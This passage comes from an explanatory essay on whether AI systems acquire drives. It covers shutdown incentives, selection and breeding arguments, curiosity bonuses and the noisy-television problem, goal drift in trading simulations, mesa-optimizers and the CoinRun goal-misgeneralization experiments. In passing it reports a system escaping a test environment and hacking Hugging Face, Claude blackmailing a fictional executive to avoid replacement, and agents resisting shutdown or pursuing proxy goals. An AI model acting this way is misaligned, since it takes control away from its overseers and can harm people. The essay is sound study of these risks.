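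Boudry accepts that future systems may have more complex aims, but says that designers should always make their goals conditional, so that a system pursues something only while it is running and subject to further instructions. The chess robot shows that the wording of the condition matters. If the robot counts only the games it wins while running, it still expects 1,000 wins from staying on and none from being unplugged. To make it indifferent to shutdown, the designer could credit it at that point with the 1,000 wins it would otherwise have had. But if the credit were 1,100 wins, the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off.

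Boudry also suggests a rule under which any resistance sets the system's reward to zero. That wouldn't deter a robot that expects no reward if it submits. The rule also controls only the reward, which doesn't fully determine the goal that the system learns. Like the dog that put its paw on the 6, the system might learn the intended lesson or only a version of it that happened to fit the training.

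These safeguards are also the kind of explicit counteraction Omohundro had in mind. He and Boudry both think designers could build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. Without such safeguards, Boudry expects the machine's goals to be narrow, while Omohundro expects them to be open-ended. It isn't obvious that either is right about goals that come from training and that nobody writes down.

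Two readers of *What Does AI Want?* challenged Boudry by citing more recent systems. One pointed out that AI agents already pursue goals, and that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles about every seven months. Another described an incident in which a system running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over a weekend, it kept moving its operations between public services with no human involved. The reader saw this as self-preservation to complete a task. If the account is accurate, it fits Omohundro's prediction, but it doesn't show a lasting desire to survive, because a system whose only goal was to finish one job might do the same until the job was done. In a better-known case, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. Boudry attributes this to the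 model's skill at continuing a human story.

### Breeding

Training gives an AI system a history of selection too, though a much shorter one than ours. Heylighen grants this, calling reinforcement learning a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. But he says that developers and users select for usefulness, and that this makes AI systems submissive and flattering, the opposite of selfish.

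Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the most influential AI systems of the future to have selfish tendencies. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. AI development meets all three, because companies make many systems and build on those that do best. Evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, and competition may weaken the safety measures that would otherwise prevent it.

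Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from mating, and ended up with meek, obedient animals. Blind selection in the wild favours self-preservation because it helps a creature leave descendants in almost any circumstances, but breeders can select for whatever they like. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild and competing with other models.

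They accept that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels objected in 2026 that farmers select animals for traits like fur colour or milk taste, which don't affect whether the farmer can control them, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which closes the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these are no harder to control now than when people could beat them. This answer has the same weakness as his earlier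 use of chess programs, because getting better at chess doesn't make a computer better at anything that would help it escape control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also pointed out that developers aren't the only breeders. Once a company publishes a model, hobbyists can modify it, platforms can favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals can favour versions that help with attacks. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. The resulting models may be harmful, as cigarettes are, but the harm comes from what people wanted.

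Two experimental systems illustrate the line Boudry draws between breeding and selection that nobody directs. In Tierra, programs copy themselves inside a sealed digital world and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses the winners, and parasites have evolved there, along with parasites of the parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces software agents that rewrite their own code, but their scores on coding tests largely determine which of them produce offspring. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests.

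He and Friederich have a good case against Hendrycks on selfishness. But the original argument requires that breeding not create drives, and that is much less clear. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie with no sheep may try to herd children or cyclists. Nobody wanted that behavior, it doesn't benefit the dog, and it didn't come from blind selection. The comparison is imperfect because breeders were reshaping a hunting drive that dogs had inherited from wolves, and a language model has no such ancestor. Still, it shows that a breeder can select for useful work and get an animal that wants to do the work whether or not it is useful.

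Boudry also replies, again quoting Drexler, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. On this view, a deployed language model has nothing at stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be a reason to avoid the word "deception", which Boudry thinks implies an interest in the outcome. But as an argument against drives, it would also imply that a neutered cat has none. The cat can have no descendants, yet it still wants food, because its wants depend on what selection favoured in the past and not on whether they now help it reproduce.

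Boudry and Friederich note that potato breeders have sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced a poisonous crop, because they chose plants by visible traits without knowing how the genes worked. Developers who reward a model for its answers are in a similar position, and may end up with a system that pursues something that merely accompanied good answers in training. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are opaque in this way, but deny that this opacity makes the selection blind in the sense that favours selfishness. That seems right, and it leaves plenty of room for drives that aren't selfish.

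### Drives on purpose

LeCun, who wrote with Zador that AI never needed a survival instinct, has since proposed a design that would include hunger and pain. Byrnes collects the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One part of the system perceives the state of the world, and another predicts the states that possible actions would lead to. A module called the intrinsic cost assigns each state a single number for how uncomfortable it is, and the system chooses actions that keep its discomfort low over the long run. Another module, the critic, learns to anticipate future discomfort, but learning cannot change the intrinsic cost itself.

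LeCun suggests that a robot's discomfort could come from dangerous heat, excessive force on its body or low energy reserves, and its comfort from new situations, human company, praise or a nearby person's joy. He writes that such agents would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions.

Hunger in this design could work like hunger in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with battery charge in place of blood sugar. The robot's want would grow as its charge ran down and fade once it had recharged. Because everything goes into one number, a low enough battery would outweigh the robot's current task. The robot would then have at least three marks of an appetite (lack, satiation and a hold on attention) without evolution.

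This means that designers choose whether machines have hunger, which is consistent with the 2019 article's claim that intelligence could serve whatever goals we set. LeCun's reasons for including such drives are practical, since they would protect the robot from damage and help it learn.

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks these drives would lead back to instrumental convergence. A robot that wants to avoid hunger, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to win them over or, better still, to make sure it doesn't need to ask them. A robot that dislikes pain has a similar reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to control anyone who might leave it with nothing new to do. Even after recharging relieves its hunger, a robot still has a reason to secure its future supply, just as people store food when they are full.

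Designers could leave out hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes suspects that a capable system needs curiosity, and he thinks that useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same problem. Designers could also treat the robot well, but Byrnes replies that kindness works on most people because they have social motives as well as selfish ones, and that a sociopath may return kindness only while doing so benefits them.

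LeCun's proposal includes social motives, but Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write them. He imagines one method in which people rate video from the robot's cameras on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers then train a network to predict the ratings and build it into the intrinsic cost. If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on a morphine drip until they thanked it deliriously for more, the network might give the scene full marks for company, interaction, joy and praise, and none for pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely, though not necessarily this one.

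He admits he is guessing at the details, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. The criticism concerns a proposed design, so we can't learn from it how often such drives would go wrong. But the proposal alone shows that designers could give a machine a drive without natural selection and without anyone intending it to be dangerous.

### What survives

The argument shows that AI systems haven't inherited hunger or lust by descent. Bostrom mentions one possible exception, a digital copy of a particular human brain, which might keep that person's motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, though they learn from what people have written about their wants. The argument also gives us good reason to reject the idea that a machine will start to want power, sex or survival for its own sake just because it has become intelligent.

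The argument doesn't establish that AI systems have no drives. Its defenders would have to rule out drives that designers install, drives that training produces by accident, and instrumental reasons in agents that can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. They have given reasons to doubt that these would amount to a selfish will to survive, but that is a narrower claim. The conclusion that machines want only what people give them is also ambiguous. People gave collies the urge to herd, but a collie that tries to herd cyclists is acting on that urge in a way no one intended.

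A lack of drives would not make AI safe, and most defenders of the argument don't say it would. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons. Heylighen, who thinks language models have no drives, reports that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions and even suicide. He blames the chatbots' readiness to please, which their makers selected for.

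## Curiosity, boredom and distraction without a human drive

People learn a great deal because they are curious, and boredom keeps them from doing the same thing forever. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI system could learn and avoid getting stuck in a rut without these drives. It can investigate something because it has worked out that the answer is likely to be useful, without enjoying the process of finding out.

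Soares separates three meanings of "curiosity" in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*: something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until it makes sense. He thinks an effective AI system will need the behaviours but won't necessarily have the drive or value curiosity for its own sake.

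### What it is worth to look

Calculating the value of information could replace curiosity. This value is how much better an agent expects to do if it can find something out before it acts.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that pays 5, or an unknown one that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing. If it has to choose blind, the unknown option is worth 3 on average, so it takes the safe 5. If it can look first, it takes the 10 when the 10 is there and falls back on the 5 when it isn't:

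0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5

Looking is therefore worth 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, so the agent looks whenever that means giving up less than 1.5 in reward, even if it has no urge to know. If the unknown option could yield at most 4, the agent would take the safe option whatever it saw, so it wouldn't give up any reward to look, though a curious person might.

The value of investigating something with no obvious use is harder to calculate. Someone who digs at an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find buried treasure that no calculation would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from past cases how often odd things turn out to matter, and set aside effort to investigate them. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, because the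 mathematics of lightning often bores students even though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

For boredom, the equivalent calculation is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, or between trying new options and using the best one found so far. Suppose one lever pays 5 on every pull. A second lever pays 10 every time with probability 0.3, and otherwise never pays, and the agent can find out which only by pulling it. With N pulls left, staying with the first lever earns 5N. Trying the second lever once and then keeping the better of the two earns, on average,

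0.3 × 10N + 0.7 × 5(N − 1) = 6.5N − 3.5

With two pulls left, the agent stays, because staying earns 10 and exploring earns 9.5, but with three left it explores, because exploring earns 16 and staying earns 15. One try shows which lever is better, and the agent uses that lever for the remaining pulls.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and eat that until the end of time. People would find this unbearably dull, but the system would be doing exactly what it preferred. A language model may complain that a task is tedious, but it could have learned to do so from human writing.

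They expect a superintelligence to use such calculations because a drive wastes effort, for instance on useless puzzle games. But they allow that an AI system rewarded early in training for exploring might develop its own instincts about information, though these would probably be unlike ours.

### When a built-in drive helps

The agent in these examples knew the payoffs and the odds and could calculate the expected value of each option, but real agents often can't. In a related objection, a commenter on Soares's post argued that a superintelligence could use planning to arrive at curious behaviour, but that it has to become intelligent first, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to learn.

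Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a drive could make up for limited computing power. They simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needed to plan eight steps to reach a worm. With a shorter plan it often foresaw no food, so it had no reason to go one way rather than another.

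The researchers then added an internal reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. The reward helped birds with limited foresight, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference to birds that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which already behaved optimally.

In a second experiment the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until it was on top of one, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked. When the researchers rewarded it only for eating, it ate fewer than one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60. When they also rewarded variety, it ate about 745, compared with 1,153 for an ideal planner that remembered where it had looked. The researchers measured success only by worms eaten, but the best reward they found gave variety a weight of 0.989 and food only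 0.147, which produced something close to boredom in the bird.

This supports a narrower version of the commenter's objection, that a drive can be the best available substitute for a calculation the agent can't do. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view of agents that can do the calculation. The essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that even limited machines may need curiosity less than animals do. A kitten has to learn to hunt for itself because it can't copy what an adult cat's brain has learned. A robot cat could start with a trained network and share its experience with every other robot cat. Gwern expects curiosity to emerge only where the surroundings are unpredictable enough to reward learning and the agent lives long enough, and remembers enough, to benefit.

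### The noisy television

Engineers have been adding curiosity bonuses to rewards since the 1990s, because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent starting from scratch may never receive any. One common bonus rewards surprise. A separate network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. Errors tend to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink as the network learns, so the agent should keep moving to new places.

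In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with a curiosity bonus instead of rewards for game scores. With one version of the bonus, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also tended to avoid dying, although they had no survival instinct. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it, so they earned little bonus there.

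The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a bonus for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random.

Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said in Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that agents left the television only when their surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on it.

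The television keeps producing a bonus for the same reason a fair coin would. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a network that has learned everything it can about the coin predicts 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The agent therefore keeps receiving a bonus for watching the coin long after it has stopped learning from it. With a door that always opens onto the same room, the error is high at first but soon falls to zero, and the bonus falls with it.

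Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain the failure in terms of the value of information. A surprise bonus is a stand-in for that value, but a poor one at the television, where the agent sees a great deal that it couldn't predict and nothing that would help it get more reward. By contrast, finding a stretch of maze empty brings no reward but gives the agent useful information, because it has less left to search.

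Agents that watch television are the clearest case of a distraction produced by reward. Nobody wanted this behavior, and it could not have come from bodily needs or evolution, because the agents had neither bodies nor ancestors. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Like some of Olds's rats at the lever, the agent had a source of reward that met no need and never ran out.

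But the comparison has limits. These were small networks from 2018, and their designers rewarded them for surprise at every step. An agent that stayed at the television was doing what its training rewarded, and was distracted only from the goal its designers had in mind. There is no evidence that it judged it should head for the exit and stayed anyway, as a gambler might.

### Remedies, and what researchers have found since

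The problem predates the experiment. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trace it to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction errors and soon ran into trouble with random environments. His remedy was to reward agents for reducing their prediction errors over time. The error for the coin is 0.25 both before and after practice, so the agent gets no reward for predicting it.

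Measuring improvement takes a lot of computing, so Burda and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They gave one network random parameters and never trained it. A second network sees the same image and learns to predict the first one's output, and the agent's bonus is the error in that prediction. The first network always gives the same output for the same image, so the target isn't random, and the error shrinks for images like those the agent has already seen. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents had struggled to earn any reward. OpenAI said the method was immune to the noisy television.

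Later tests contradict that. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used a task in which a car explores a valley, and added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random readings. With OpenAI's method, the share of possible states the agent visited fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 38.5%. This is probably because each random reading has a right answer but is also new, so the second network keeps making mistakes. With the paper's own method, which returns to rewarding improvement, the share fell by only 12.4%. Without the noise, however, several older methods explored more of the valley than the paper's method did.

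The television was still a standard test in 2026. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a grid of 900 cells, half of which showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the network's average error on the predictable cells was 7.1 when its agent followed Schmidhuber's original bonus and 2.9 when it followed his revised one. The lowest error any network could achieve on the random cells was about 7.1.

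Lidayan and colleagues suggest a more general fix, giving the agent a bonus only for increases in a measure that never falls and has a ceiling, such as the number of different places visited in a finite maze. The agent can't keep earning this bonus forever, whatever it watches. They proved that, under these conditions, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the reward for the task itself.

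People may fall into the same trap. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had volunteers click through a network of images to find one of three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One action led into a region of 50 images where most clicks jumped to another image at random. Among the 57 people analysed, those who had found only the 2-franc prize returned to this region round after round. Even some who already knew the way to the 4-franc prize, the largest, spent time there. A model based on seeking rarely seen images matched participants' choices better than models based on seeking surprise or information. The researchers compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

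### Claude and the photographs of Yellowstone

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The company reported that while staff were recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic presented this as one of several amusing errors. A single episode can't show what caused this behaviour, which resembles that of a bored employee. At least four explanations are possible, and each suggests a different way to prevent a repeat.

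| Explanation | How it would lead to the photographs | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model misreads the screen or clicks the wrong link | A clearer screen layout |
| Irrelevant context | A page mentions or shows the park, and the model follows it up | Removing the mention |
| Drift | Earlier steps away from the task make further ones more likely | Restarting with a clean record |
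| A want | The model seeks out such pictures | None of these, since it would look for another route |

To show that Claude wanted to see landscapes, researchers would have to rerun the task many times and find that it looked for them when nothing on the screen suggested them, and that its work suffered as a result. The noisy television experiment provides this kind of evidence, because agents delayed reaching the goal only when the television was there.

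Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied drift more systematically in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model was told to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then came under pressure from news stories and emails to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but were never ordered to switch. The drift score compares a model's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

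All four models drifted to some degree, and in both directions. With brief instructions, the scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A model that strongly wanted one of these outcomes should have resisted pressure away from it. Still, the models gave up profit more readily than the environment, and Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models' own preferences or the wording of the messages explained the difference. Messages also worked better when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. Trained preferences may therefore affect which way a model drifts, even if they don't cause the drift.

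In some runs, the researchers told the model to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to switch. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse most models were at switching. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, and the models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

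In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models released in 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already drifted. Several now drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the trading tests. These models had kept to their goal when starting afresh, so the inherited record must have caused the drift.

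In a version of the experiment where the goal changed from cutting emissions to profit, most of the models that took over recognised the new goal but failed to follow it fully. They put each new budget into profitable shares, as instructed, and failed only to sell the low-emission shares the fund already held. These trades suggest that the models were unlike Leontius, whose desire to look at the corpses defeated his judgement that he shouldn't. A model that wanted to protect the environment would have had good reason to buy more low-emission shares.

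## How selection can produce a drive for a proxy

The agents that watched television were pursuing surprise, which their designers had rewarded at every step. Training can also leave a system pursuing what researchers call a proxy goal, something that merely accompanied success. They usually illustrate this with biology, where selection for reproduction produced a desire for sex.

### Sex without children

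Among our distant ancestors, those who wanted sex tended to have more children than those who didn't, so the desire spread. A desire for children wasn't necessary, because sex led to children often enough without one. Now that people have reliable contraception, many have sex for decades while taking care not to reproduce.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the comparison with AI in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). Simple animals rely on fixed responses. An insect might mate with anything bearing a red dot, which usually works but would also lead it to try to mate with a Japanese flag. More complex animals have drives and work out how to satisfy them. Hunger can lead Alexander to a slice of Swiss cheese in his fridge, although none of his distant ancestors saw a fridge.

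Alexander knows that he has a sex drive because it helped his ancestors reproduce, but knowing this doesn't replace the drive with a wish to reproduce. He wants children because he likes them, yet he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. By the same reasoning, an AI system could understand exactly how training had given it a proxy goal and still pursue that goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner also draws on the human case, arguing that a system trained by reward need not want reward.

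In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce creatures that cared only about copying their genes and had sex only to reproduce. One reason is that selection can favour only variations that occur. Alexander points out that a reptile can respond to a physical sensation, but even an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, was nowhere near understanding what a gene variant is.

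A creature that did understand would still have a lot to work out. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realise that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need to make that calculation, and will do about as well as long as pain remains a reliable sign of harm.

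Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* People who persistently pursued hot meals and sharper axes had more descendants than people who lazed around, even though neither goal is about having descendants. They expect such a mismatch between what a creature wants and what selection favored to do little harm until the creature becomes clever enough to get what it wants in new ways.

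### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether a simulated animal does better when it gets reward for more than success itself. The animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed from one animal's world to the next. Eating stopped the animal's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

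Each animal learned by trial and error for 75,000 steps. It kept an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it moved that estimate toward the reward it had just received plus the discounted value of its new situation.

The researchers then searched for the reward that would make such a learner fittest. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

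| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The researchers ignored the bottom row when they analysed thirst, because the animals were almost always hungry. In the top row, a hungry animal received 0.04 more reward at each step if it wasn't thirsty. A drink kept thirst away for ten steps on average, so it was worth about 0.4 in total even if the animal ate nothing, compared with about 0.5 for a meal. The best reward function therefore made relief from thirst rewarding for its own sake, although water never counted toward fitness.

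Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating also penalised thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made relieving thirst so rewarding that the animals were seldom thirsty but ate too little.

Relief from thirst probably helped because its reward came immediately. An animal rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of water from meals that come many steps later, and this kind of learning passes credit back slowly. But Singh and colleagues built a world where thirst prevents eating, and they limited the reward functions to hunger and thirst. Their search could determine how much thirst should matter, but it couldn't produce a proxy they hadn't thought of.

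In another experiment, they put the food in two boxes. Food escaped soon after a box opened, so the animal had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a version in which the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Some other reward functions led animals to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those animals didn't stop to eat.

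The researchers compare this behaviour to play. They add that sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but that both are "merely predictors of evolutionary success, not that success itself". They also quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. An agent without this understanding can do better by also wanting things like food and sex.

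Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a later simulation in which rewards evolved through births and deaths, as they do in nature, rather than by testing thousands of reward functions and keeping the best. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. This suggests that selection firmly establishes a proxy only when having it makes a real difference to survival.

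In all these simulations, selection acted on the reward, and each animal learned from the reward it was born with. AI developers usually choose the reward themselves and use it to train a policy. A developer could choose the right reward and still get a policy that pursues something else.

### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues describe how selection could produce a drive for a proxy. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does something useful by keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

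A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that earn a high reward. If it finds a network that also searches, by considering plans and choosing among them, that network is a learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Training keeps whatever objective led to good scores, and nobody writes that objective directly.

To explain when training would produce such a network, they measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Making the network able to do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the bits from training. The rest have to stretch across all N situations, while the network can apply its own search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

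(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and giving the network 10 bits of search uses up 500, then with 10 kinds of situation, a network that doesn't search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each, and one that searches gets 500 / 10 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, the first gets 10 bits for each and the second gets 15. So narrow tasks favour fixed responses, like the insect's, and varied ones favour planning. Hubinger and colleagues say this toy model makes many questionable assumptions, including that each situation needs a completely different policy.

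A learned optimizer can score well in training while pursuing the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with two cleaning robots. The first robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors, which they call a side-effect proxy because clean floors are a side effect of the sweeping. This robot would scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it could. The second has an instrumental proxy: its objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans floors only as a means to that. It cleans well until it discovers that it can fill the vacuum with soil from a potted plant instead. Sexual desire fits the side-effect pattern, since people who wanted sex had children as a result.

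Good scores may not show whether a system has learned the intended goal or a proxy, as with the dog whose every sum came to 6. Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, the lamp always lights ten seconds after the press, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press as often as they can. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but the training algorithm changes the system according to its score, and both systems score the same.

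Hubinger and colleagues give two further reasons to expect proxies. There are many more proxies than correct objectives, so some proxies will probably be simpler. A system also has to learn how its actions affect a proxy before it can benefit from learning how the proxy relates to the real objective, so it may learn to pursue the proxy first. More training might or might not make the system better aligned. These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues thought learned optimizers would arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a learned optimizer.

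### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced proxy goals in real networks. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

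The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward in CoinRun was correct in every training level, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The coding task was different because its grader was flawed and tested only three inputs. The CoinRun agent missed the reward because it was pursuing something else.

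To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The system's value function, which predicts reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The same reward had produced different proxies in two parts of the system, with the part that chose actions learning to move right and the value function learning to favor reaching the wall.

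*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped, without looking for anything. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. A character that runs right will hit many coins by accident, and the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

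When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomness helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level and found that the agent then pursued coins placed anywhere.

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese in increasingly large regions around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed reaching the cheese.

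Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, tried a different remedy. Their agent used new levels, without rewards, to produce two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person could then pick the right one. With that one answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The test covered one game, and the company's algorithm is proprietary.

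In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent's behavior is closer to an appetite that distracts. The agent collects keys to open chests, and gets reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it turned to the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them.

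The agent kept pursuing keys after doing so had stopped being useful, and this took effort away from the chests, as an appetite might. But the agent didn't lack anything that keys would supply, and it had never learned that it could have too many. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimizers. A network could learn to run right, or to head for keys, without comparing plans.

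### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Pope (2023), one of several critics of the comparison, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training are too different for one to tell us about the other. Evolution shapes a brain that can learn and its built-in rewards, and each person then learns from scratch. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years that evolution takes to make one. AI training has no such division, because it directly changes the parameters that produce the behaviour.

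Pope treats ancestral and modern people as separate training runs, because someone who grows up with contraception has a brain that learned in the modern world from birth. He therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained people in the ancestral world and then released them into the modern one. The worry about AI, by contrast, concerns one trained system that behaves differently in new conditions. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he argues that we should look at how people acquire values during their lives.

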